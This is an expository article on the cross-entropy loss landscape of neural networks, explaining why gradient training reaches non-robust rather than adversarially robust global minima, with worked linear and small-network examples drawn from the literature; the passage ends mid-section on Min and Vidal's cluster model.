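# Robust and non-robust global minima of the cross-entropy loss, and which of them gradient training reaches

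## Cross-entropy loss, global minima and robustness

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training neural networks to classify inputs. It measures how badly a network does on a set of labelled examples. Training lowers the loss step by step by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. In a large network, a great many weight settings bring the loss about as low as it can go. The resulting classifiers agree on the training examples but can disagree almost anywhere else, including very close to those examples.

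Two networks can both classify every training image correctly, with a loss near zero, yet a change too faint for a person to notice may flip the first network's answer and not affect the second's. Why ordinary training tends to produce the first kind is one of two questions that Li and Li (2024) address in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. The result is puzzling because the second kind is often available. For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After standard training, it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% when a one-step attack could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adversarial training, which updates the weights on attacked images, the same architecture scored 98.8%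 on clean images, 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

The second network was trained to minimise a different loss, the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The unchanged image is one of the permitted versions, so its loss can be no higher. Weights that drove the adversarial training loss to zero would therefore drive the ordinary loss to zero as well.

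### From scores to a loss

Write θ for the list of all weights. For an input x, a network with K classes outputs K raw scores, or logits, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and its answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The cross-entropy loss on an example x with correct class y is −log p_y(x), where log is the natural logarithm. The training loss L(θ) is the average of this loss over the n training examples. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, calls this kind of average an empirical risk. The true risk is the average loss over the distribution that the examples come from, which nobody can compute from a finite sample.

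With two classes the formula becomes simpler. Label the classes +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the correct class's exponential gives the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))

The margin on an example is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Much of the theory replaces the logistic loss with the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), which is easier to analyze and nearly identical once the margin is large.

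| Margin y f(x) | Probability of the correct class | Logistic loss | Exponential loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.00672 | 0.00674 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 |

This margin is a difference of scores, not a distance in input space, although the literature uses "margin" for both.

### Why the minimum lies at infinity

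The logistic loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but is positive at every finite margin, so no finite weights give a training loss of zero. If some weights classify every training example correctly, however, others bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. In a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, for example, multiplying those weights by a large number c multiplies every margin by c. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that the infimum of the loss is zero, that no weight vector attains it, and that in general infinitely many directions lead to it.

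The loss also has no critical point at any finite w. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument for this. The gradient is a sum of the vectors −y_i x_i, each with a positive coefficient. If w* classifies all the data correctly, then y_i w*·x_i is positive for every i, so the inner product of w* with the gradient is a sum of strictly negative terms. The gradient therefore cannot be zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step keeps moving, and the length of w grows without bound.

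Networks with several layers behave similarly, and the simplest case is the homogeneous network. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) defines a network as homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional networks are homogeneous if they use the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), and have no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). Their degree equals their number of layers, so doubling every weight of a three-layer network multiplies its scores by eight. Bias terms usually break exact homogeneity, but they do not create a finite minimum. If the last layer is linear, scaling up that layer alone sends the loss on correctly classified data to zero.

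A global minimum of the training loss on perfectly fitted data is thus a direction in weight space rather than a point. A tiny network from Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, makes this concrete. It has two neurons and a one-dimensional input:

f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0)

The training set is x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. Because the output weights are fixed, the network is homogeneous of degree one even with its biases. With (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = c·(0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the margins are c and c, the exponential loss is exp(−c), and the predicted label changes at x = 0, midway between the points. With c·(1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), the margins are c and 2c, the loss again goes to zero as c grows, and the predicted label changes at x = −1/3. Both directions are global minima, but they have different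 decision boundaries, which stay fixed as c grows.

A network may therefore reach 100% training accuracy and still have a sizeable loss. A low enough loss, however, guarantees perfect training accuracy. If the average logistic loss over n training examples is below (ln 2)/n, no single example can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so every margin is positive and every example is classified correctly.

Soudry and colleagues saw the weights drift towards infinity in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, the norm of the weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The loss on held-out images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the network's error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Larger weights magnify the scores on every image, which increases the loss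 on those the network still misclassifies.

Some common changes to the data or the objective remove this behaviour. Label noise does so only when it makes a perfect fit impossible. If one image appears many times in the training set and 10% of the copies carry the wrong one of two labels, the best score for it is finite, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and the average loss on those copies cannot fall below 0.325. Noise on distinct images need not have this effect, since a large network can fit the wrong labels too. Label smoothing with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for the other gives every example the same finite optimum and minimum loss. Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which eventually increases by more than larger weights can reduce the loss, so the minimum is at finite weights. Soudry and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers, the minimiser at a fixed λ also generally differs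 in direction from the one that unpenalised gradient descent approaches.

### Gradient descent, gradient flow and overparameterisation

Gradient descent repeats one update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. In practice, most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, a continuous path with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists prefer it because the path cannot overshoot and because a generalised gradient can handle the kink in ReLU. However, time along the flow is not a count of training steps, so a theorem about where the flow ends up does not establish whether a real run gets close within a practical number of updates.

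The direction that training takes matters because modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, usually far more. Even in the linear case, when the data are separable and the input has more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many unit-length weight vectors classify the training set correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that only some of them do well on new data. Golikov describes how large networks can fit the real training data together with extra, randomly labelled examples. Such networks classify the training set perfectly but do poorly on other data.

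The training loss of a network is non-convex in its weights, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach a global minimum. For networks of practical size it still does, and Golikov adds that the minimum it finds typically performs well on new data. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some minima rather than others without an explicit penalty. Good performance on new data does not establish whether this bias also favours robust minima.

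### Adversarial examples and the robust radius

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they used an optimisation procedure to find barely visible changes to images that changed the network's answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda that is altered so that people see no difference, but the network no longer labels it a panda. Formally, x + δ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier is right about x but wrong about x + δ, and the size of δ is at most a budget ε.

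The size of a change to an image is measured with a norm. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The usual benchmark budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also adopts them. The two budgets are not equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 makes a change of l2 length 1.74, above the l2 budget of 0.5.

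The robust radius of a classifier at an input x is the size of the smallest change to x that alters its prediction. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*MACER*, 2020) set the radius to zero where the classifier is wrong. Smorodinsky and colleagues define the radius for a training set as the smallest radius over its examples.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the exact l2 distance from an input x to the decision boundary of a linear classifier with score w·x + b as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. When the score is positive, the shortest path to the boundary runs directly against w. In l-infinity, the attacker instead shifts every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that moves the score toward zero, and the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weights.

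Two linear classifiers with no bias, one with weights (3, 4) and the other with weights (10, −10), both have a margin of 10 on the training points (2, 1), labelled +1, and (−2, −1), labelled −1. Their training loss is therefore the same, 0.0000454. The first has an l2 radius of 10/5 = 2 and an l-infinity radius of 10/7 ≈ 1.43, while the second has radii of 0.71 and 0.5. Doubling either weight vector lowers its loss to about 0.000000002 but leaves its radii unchanged, because the margin and the norm both double. In any homogeneous network, rescaling the weights does not change the predicted labels, so it does not change the radii either. Robustness depends only on the direction of the weights, and both classifiers can have a very low training loss.

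No such formula exists for deep networks. Computing the radius in the l1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) is NP-hard, and Zhai and colleagues expect the same of l2. Experiments therefore estimate upper and lower bounds. A successful attack of size ε proves that the radius is at most ε. Certificates give a lower bound, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main ways to obtain one: formal verification, averaging the classifier's answers over random noise, and building the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Mądry and colleagues measured the 89.3% with an attack, so a better attack could lower it.

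### Robustness, test accuracy and changed data

Test accuracy, the share of correct answers on unseen examples from the same source as the training data, is a poor guide to the robust radius. Two of the MNIST networks in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues had zero training error and test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, yet alterations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made them misclassify every training image. A linear classifier trained with very heavy weight decay got 20% of the test images wrong, but reducing its accuracy to zero took alterations of 0.14. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that linear classifiers, not just deep networks, have this problem.

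The most robust current models are still less accurate on clean images than the best standard models. Bunzel compares 98 CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget, and the most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best standard model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but the robust models are still 7.6 points less accurate on average than standard models of the same or a closely related architecture.

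A third property is how a network behaves on changed data. Photographs taken in fog or with a different camera differ from the training set in ways that no adversary chose, and often by far more than any adversarial budget allows. Random noise is the simplest case. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial alterations, the same two MNIST networks misclassified only 5% and 4.3% of the images. The directions that cause errors are rare enough that random sampling seldom finds one, so a network can do well on noisy images and still have a very small robust radius.

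## Why the loss is non-convex in the weights and what this changes

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits but not in the weights of a network.

Convexity in the logits takes one calculation. The loss on an example with correct class y is

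log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)] − f_y

The second derivative of this loss along a direction v = (v₁, …, v_K) in the logits is Σ p_k v_k² − (Σ p_k v_k)², where the p_k are the softmax probabilities. This is the variance of a quantity that takes the value v_k with probability p_k, so it cannot be negative.

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and a linear classifier's logits are linear in its weights, so its training loss is also convex in the weights. In a deep network, however, the map from weights to outputs is non-convex because the weights of different layers multiply each other and nonlinear activations come in between, as Vidal, Bruna and colleagues explain in *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017).

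The multiplication alone is enough. Take the network f(x) = uwx, with one hidden neuron and no activation function, and a single training example x = 1 labelled +1. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−uw))

At (u, w) = (a, a) and at (−a, −a), the loss is log(1 + exp(−a²)), which is 0.000123 for a = 3. The loss is not convex in (u, w), because at the midpoint (0, 0) it is log 2 ≈ 0.693, while a convex loss could be at most 0.000123 there.

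The origin is a saddle point because the gradient there is zero and the loss falls along the line u = w but rises along u = −w. Gradient flow that starts on the line u = −w converges to the saddle, where the loss is log 2. From every other starting point, the loss goes to zero.

### Different weights, same function

The loss of a wider network is non-convex for a related reason. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but the same function. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, about 3.6 million for h = 10.

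Suppose the loss were convex. The average of all h! reordered weight settings would then have a loss no higher than the original. In that average, all neurons in the layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, so one neuron could replace the whole layer. Convexity would therefore imply that a layer with one neuron can fit any data as well as a wide layer can. This is false even for two training points, x = 1 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1, and a ReLU network without biases. Two neurons can compute

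c·max(cx, 0) − c·max(−cx, 0) = c²x

and the loss goes to zero as c grows. A single neuron outputs zero at one of the two points, so its average loss cannot fall below (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.347.

Reordering neurons is a discrete symmetry, so it creates separate copies of a minimum. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) contrasts it with continuous symmetries, which turn a minimum into a connected set of minima. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all logits equally, so the softmax probabilities don't change. ReLU networks also have redundancy that neither reordering nor rescaling explains. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 0 outputs zero on every input whether its bias is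 −1 or 0.

These symmetries do not affect robustness because they do not change any predictions. Zhao and colleagues also define a weaker, data-dependent symmetry, which preserves the outputs on a given set of inputs but not necessarily on others. Applying such a symmetry can move the decision boundary without changing the training loss.

### Paths between minima

A non-convex loss can have separate valleys, as it does for the network f(x) = uwx. A low loss requires u and w to have the same sign, and any continuous path from both positive to both negative crosses uw = 0, where the loss is log 2. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy et al., 2025) proves a general version for linear networks with square weight matrices, under squared loss and with full-rank data. The minima of a network with l layers form 2^(l−1) disconnected pieces, whatever the width.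 If the layers have at least two neurons, then for any two minima, reordering the neurons of one can move it into the same piece as the other.

Spare neurons can remove the barrier. If the small network has a second neuron, its score on the training example is u₁w₁ + u₂w₂. With the first neuron at (3, 3) and the second at (0, 0), the score is 9. The first neuron can then reach (−3, −3) in three straight-line moves: the second neuron moves to (3, 3), the first moves through zero to (−3, −3), and the second returns to (0, 0). The score never drops below 9 along this path, so the loss never exceeds about 0.000123, even though the first neuron passes through the point that was a barrier before.

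Experiments on large networks found similar paths, which researchers call mode connectivity. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks (a convolutional architecture) trained on CIFAR-10, the test error rose to 90%, chance level for ten classes. They then looked for a path made of two straight segments, using gradient descent to move the bend so as to lower the loss at randomly sampled points along the path. The resulting paths had nearly constant training loss and test error. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which lay 50 apart in weight space, found different paths, with bends 29.6 apart.

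Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result using a chain of intermediate networks. Their method moves each network toward lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so the networks cannot slide back to the ends. They conjectured that all weights with loss below a certain low value form a single connected region.

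Both groups used weight decay, so their minima lie at finite weights. The endpoints computed different functions, so they were not symmetric copies of each other. In Draxler and colleagues' ResNets and DenseNets, any two minima shared at most 70% of their test errors. Garipov and colleagues found that the predictions of a network partway along a path differed enough from the endpoint's that averaging the two sets of predictions improved accuracy.

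Later work extended the finding to other models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) connected pairs of image-generating diffusion models and pairs of small models that match images with text. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the path between two independently trained networks that learn addition modulo 97, and ten repetitions gave similar results.

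Proofs cover a narrower range of settings than the experiments. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues review a theorem for networks that have piecewise linear activations and layers that narrow towards the output. In these networks, if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons for N training examples, the weights with loss below any given value form one connected region. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem would require at least 50,001 neurons in that layer. *Model Merging* (2026), a review, concludes that such results rule out isolated bad valleys in the settings they cover, but are not a general theorem for deep networks.

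Straight low-loss paths are rarer than curved ones. According to Yao and colleagues, straight paths usually appear when two networks share the early part of their training, or after the neurons of one network are reordered to match the other. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues cite evidence that the absence of a straight path can mean that two models rely on different attributes of the input. Curved paths don't show whether two models differ in this way.

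Training can be more likely to end at some points in a low-loss region than at others, even if the region is connected. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), stochastic gradient descent restricted to a low-loss path drifted towards its flatter parts, and the drift was stronger when the updates were noisier.

### Several minima without non-convexity

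It is tempting to blame non-convexity for the existence of many different minima, but the linear classifiers discussed earlier have them too, and their loss is convex. Take two training points, (1, 1) labelled +1 and (−1, −1) labelled −1, and a linear classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both margins equal w₁ + w₂, so the training loss is

log(1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂)))

The loss approaches zero as the weights grow in any direction with w₁ + w₂ > 0, including (1, 0) and (1, 1). The l2 robust radius at both training points is (w₁ + w₂)/‖w‖, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 2/√2 ≈ 1.414 for (1, 1). No classifier can have a radius above 1.414 at both points, since they lie 2.828 apart. The weights (90, −81) have a radius of only 0.074, although their loss is the same as at (9, 0) and at every point on the line segment between them.

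Gradient descent nevertheless converges to the direction (1, 1) from every starting point. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of (1, 1), so each update adds the same amount to both weights. The difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value while the sum grows without bound, so the ratio of the weights tends to one.

Soudry and colleagues proved the general result. For any linearly separable data, any start and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

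w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction. Among linear classifiers without a bias term, this direction has the largest l2 robust radius on the training set.

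The exponential tail of the loss explains this. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−m). As the weights grow, all margins grow, and the examples with the smallest margins outweigh the rest by an increasing factor. Eventually the updates come almost entirely from these examples, the support vectors. The limit direction is then a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies ŵ. The initial weights have a fixed length, so they become negligible next to the accumulated updates. For cross-entropy with more than two classes, Soudry and colleagues proved the analogous result for almost all separable datasets.

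Three qualifications matter for robustness.

The direction converges extremely slowly, approaching its limit like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. In the two-point example, suppose training starts at (10, 0), where the loss is already 0.0000454 and the radius is 1. With a step size of 1, the radius takes about 10³⁰ updates to reach 1.4, which happens when w₁ + w₂ = 70. In theory the starting weights don't affect the limit, but they can determine the radius reached in any practical amount of training.

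A bias term also changes which boundary gradient descent reaches. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² rather than ‖w‖² under the margin constraints. Suppose the data are two one-dimensional points, x = 10 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The most robust boundary is the midpoint, x = 4.5, with a radius of 5.5. Gradient descent tends to the direction w = 0.5, b = −0.5, which puts the boundary at x = 1, with a radius of 2. The problem is convex and the limit is the same from every start, but the limit is far from the most robust minimum.

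Convexity alone does not remove the influence of the starting point. The squared loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² on the earlier two points is also convex, and gradient descent on it still preserves w₁ − w₂. But the weights stop at a finite minimum instead of growing indefinitely as they do under cross-entropy, so the difference never becomes negligible. The point (1, 0) is already a minimum, so training that starts there stays there, with radius 1, while training that starts at the origin reaches (0.5, 0.5), with radius 1.414.

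### How non-convexity lets the start decide the limit

Unbounded growth removes the influence of the start only if updates add to the weights without depending on their current values too strongly. A small change to the linear classifier breaks this condition. Keep the same two training points, and replace each weight by a square:

f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂

This model is still linear in the input, but its loss is not convex in u. Both margins are m = u₁² + u₂², so (a, a) and (−a, −a) have low loss for large a, while their midpoint has a loss of log 2. Gradient flow gives

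du₁/dt = 2u₁/(1 + exp(m))

du₂/dt = 2u₂/(1 + exp(m))

Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, and the rate 2/(1 + exp(m)) is the same for both. Dividing each equation by its weight shows that log|u₁| and log|u₂| increase by equal amounts, so u₁/u₂ never changes. Ordinary gradient descent preserves the ratio exactly as well, since each step multiplies both weights by the same factor. From every start except the origin, m goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero, but the classifier keeps the direction (u₁², u₂²) that it had at the beginning. Its robust radius is

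(u₁² + u₂²)/√(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴)

| Initial weights | Limit radius of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | Limit direction of u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ | Limit radius of u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.414 | (1, 0.25) | 1.213 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.414 | (1, 0.01) | 1.010 |

For positive u₁ and u₂, the two models can represent exactly the same classifiers. They have the same data and loss function, and the training loss tends to zero in both. They differ only in how the weights enter the score. In the first model the radius always tends to its maximum, but in the second no amount of training improves it. The general theory of margin maximisation does not single out a direction in the second model either, because every u of length one gives both points a margin of exactly 1.

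That tie comes from the symmetry of the data, and breaking the symmetry removes most of the dependence on the starting point. If the points are instead (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), u₂ grows at half the rate of u₁, so u₂/u₁ tends to zero and the classifier tends to the direction (1, 0) from every starting point with u₁ ≠ 0. Its radius tends to 1, while the ordinary linear classifier reaches the maximum of 1.118. Non-convexity therefore allows the limit to depend on the starting point but does not guarantee it. Experiments would be needed to tell whether initial weights have a comparable effect in practical networks.

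### Bad local minima and wide networks

Training can also fail to reach any global minimum. In a ReLU network, the usual cause is a neuron that outputs zero on an example and so receives no gradient from it. If every neuron that could raise the example's score outputs zero on it, gradient descent may be unable to correct the error.

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* for networks with one hidden layer, training only that layer's incoming weights. They used the hinge loss, max(1 − y f(x), 0), which, unlike cross-entropy, reaches zero at finite weights. For every linearly separable dataset, they constructed a local minimum of the ReLU network with a loss above 1/2. Adding neurons does not eliminate such minima, but it can make training unlikely to end at one.

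In their example, the training set consists of d mutually perpendicular unit vectors, all labelled +1, and the network has k neurons with output weight +1 and k with output weight −1. Training fails if all k positive neurons start out inactive on some example. With symmetric random initial weights, this happens to a given example with probability 2^(−k). For d = 1,000, their bounds imply that stochastic gradient descent gets stuck with at least 99% probability if the network has 14 hidden neurons or fewer, and reaches a global minimum with at least 99% probability if it has 36 or more. The mechanism does not depend on the hinge loss. Under cross-entropy, a stuck example in this set-up would end with a score of zero and a loss of log 2.

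Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, removes the problem in this setting. Brutzkus and colleagues proved that the hinge loss is still non-convex, but that every critical point is a global minimum on linearly separable data. Stochastic gradient descent reaches a global minimum after a bounded number of updates, and with suitably scaled initial weights the bound does not depend on the number of neurons.

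Other guarantees also hold only in restricted settings. Golikov reviews proofs that all local minima are global in linear networks and in sufficiently wide nonlinear ones, but notes that these proofs give no guarantee about the speed of training. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, studied squared loss in shallow networks with a one-dimensional input and trained only the biases. They showed that gradient flow from a random start avoids all local minima whose loss is much higher than the optimum, with a probability that tends to one as the width grows. When they simulated deeper networks and trained all the weights, the final loss was typically very close to the optimum but did not reach it.

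Proofs that wide networks reach a near-zero training loss often use the tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, this is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)

The kernel determines how much a gradient step on x changes the output at x′. Golikov explains that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel becomes non-random as the width goes to infinity and stays constant during training. The outputs then change almost as they would in a linear model, and the loss is convex in the outputs. For squared loss, the outputs follow a linear differential equation with an exact solution. In networks of realistic width, the kernel changes during training.

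Because the minimum of cross-entropy lies at infinity, a network of fixed width eventually moves far from its initial weights, and the kernel need not stay constant. An argument based on a constant kernel can still cover the first part of training, until the average loss falls below (ln 2)/n, which guarantees perfect training accuracy. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow then takes the loss to zero for homogeneous networks that satisfy some regularity conditions.

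## Robust and non-robust global minima of the same training set

Some of the linear classifiers discussed earlier had the same training loss but very different robust radii. This can also happen in networks with a hidden layer. For some simple kinds of data, one can write down two sets of weights by hand, check that both drive the loss to zero, and compute how large an input change each classifier withstands.

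### Strong and weak features in the same image

Li and Li did this for a simplified model of images. An input consists of P patches, each a vector of d numbers, and belongs to one of k classes. Every class j has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j. All 2k features are unit vectors along different coordinate axes, so each feature occupies one coordinate of a patch. In an example of class y, a few patches carry the robust feature and all the others carry the non-robust one:

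x_p = α u_y + noise (robust patch)

x_p = β v_y + noise (non-robust patch)

The robust feature u_y is strong but sparse, like a cat's ears, which appear in only a few patches of a photograph. The non-robust feature v_y is weak but dense, like a texture that blends into the background. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at least β but much smaller than α. This is enough to erase v_y from a patch, but not u_y.

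The network applies one filter per class to every patch and adds up the results:

F_i(X) = Σ_p σ(w_i·x_p)

Here σ is a ReLU with a smoothed kink. Li and Li's Proposition 3.1 sets w_i = γv_i. As γ grows, the training loss goes to nearly zero, but the adversarial error (the share of new examples on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer) goes to nearly 1. Proposition 3.2 sets w_i = γu_i instead, and both the training loss and the adversarial error go to nearly zero as γ grows. In both results, "nearly" means up to terms that vanish as d grows.

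Suppose one of 16 patches is robust with α = 40, the other 15 are non-robust with β = 1, and the budget is ε = 1.2. We ignore the noise and assume γ is large enough that the smoothing does not matter.

With the filters γv, the correct class scores 15γ on a clean input and every other class scores zero. The attacker picks a wrong class y′ and, in each weak patch, subtracts 1 from the coordinate of v_y and adds 1.2 to that of v_y′. The correct class now scores zero and the wrong one 18γ. With the filters γu, the correct class scores 40γ on a clean input. The best attack reduces the correct class's robust feature in the strong patch to 38.8 and adds 1.2 to the wrong class's robust feature in all 16 patches. The correct class then scores 38.8γ and the wrong one 19.2γ, so the input is still classified correctly.

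The example uses a value as large as α = 40 because a single strong patch has to outweigh what the attacker can add in all the patches together. That requires α > (P + 1)ε, or 20.4 here. This requirement conflicts with one of Li and Li's assumptions. They call the non-robust feature denser if, for some τ ≥ 0, the sum of β^τ over its patches is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust patches. With τ = 0 this just compares the number of patches, 15 against 1. Their analysis of training, however, assumes τ ≥ 3. In the example α³ would then have to be well below 15, so α would be below 2.5 and the attacker would defeat γu.

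Adding a bias to each filter resolves the conflict. If the filter computes σ(γ(u_i·x_p − ε)), the attacker cannot activate it by perturbing a patch without u_i, and the classifier is robust whenever α > 2ε. With 1,001 patches, one of them robust, and α = 5, β = 1 and ε = 1.2, the sum of cubes is 125 for the robust patch and 1,000 for the others. The correct class keeps a score of at least 2.6γ under any attack, while the other classes stay at zero. Robust and non-robust minima therefore coexist on this kind of data too, but the robust one needs filter biases, which Li and Li's network lacks.

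### One neuron per training example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, also use biases to keep neurons inactive, but they don't require data with built-in features. Their training set consists of m inputs of length √d in d dimensions, with arbitrary labels of +1 and −1. The only condition is that, for some constant c < 1, the inner product of any two inputs is at most cd in absolute value. If the number of random inputs grows no faster than a power of d, they meet this condition with c = 1/2, with probability tending to one as d grows.

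The network has one hidden neuron for each training example:

f(x) = Σ_j y_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0)

w_j = 2x_j / (d(1 − c))

b_j = −(1 + c)/(1 − c)

On training example x_j, the input to neuron j is 2/(1 − c) − (1 + c)/(1 − c) = 1, because x_j·x_j = d. On any other training example x_i, the inner product x_i·x_j is at most cd, so the input is at most 2c/(1 − c) − (1 + c)/(1 − c) = −1 and the neuron outputs zero. Exactly one neuron is therefore active on each training example, and f(x_i) = y_i.

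Shifting x_i by a vector of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes the input to each neuron by at most 1/2, because each w_j has length 2/((1 − c)√d). Neuron i still receives at least 1/2 and the others at most −1/2, so the predicted label cannot change. The same argument works for any shift shorter than (1 − c)√d/2, so the robust radius exceeds (1 − c)√d/4 at every training example. As before, scaling up all the weights and biases sends the training loss to zero without changing the radii.

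No classifier can achieve a radius of larger order than √d on every input. Two inputs of length √d are at most 2√d apart, so if their labels differ, at least one of them has a radius of √d or less.

The same training set can also have minima that are far less robust. For 10,000 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100, the argument above holds with c = 0, and the radius is at least 50. The linear classifier g(x) = w·x with w = Σ y_i x_i/d also scores exactly +1 or −1 on every training example, so its training loss is the same. Two ReLU neurons can compute it as max(w·x, 0) − max(−w·x, 0), and the remaining neurons can have zero weights. But w has length 1, so its radius is exactly 1. Each coordinate needs to change by only 0.01, because the effects of all 10,000 changes add up in a single score. Vardi and colleagues also proved that, on data of this kind, gradient flow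 tends to networks with small radii.

The robust network has memorised its training set and is robust only around those examples. A new random input has a small inner product with every x_j, so no neuron activates and the score is zero, which gives no prediction.

### Class averages and single clusters

Robust and non-robust minima can also coexist when both classify new data well. Min and Vidal (2024) consider this setting in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, using K clusters whose centres μ₁, …, μ_K are perpendicular unit vectors, with a little Gaussian noise around each. K₁ clusters belong to the positive class and K₂ to the negative class. The labels give the class but not the cluster, as when images of digits are labelled only as even or odd.

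One classifier has two neurons, each pointing along the average of one class's centres:

F(x) = max(Σ₊ μ_k·x, 0) − max(Σ₋ μ_k·x, 0)

Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and the negative clusters. The other classifier has a neuron for each cluster and raises its output to a power p:

G(x) = Σ₊ max(μ_k·x, 0)^p − Σ₋ max(μ_k·x, 0)^p

The robust and non-robust classifiers both output exactly 1 at the centre of a positive cluster and −1 at the centre of a negative one. Min and Vidal proved that both also classify almost all new examples correctly if the dimension is high enough for the amount of noise and the number of clusters, so clean test accuracy does not distinguish them.

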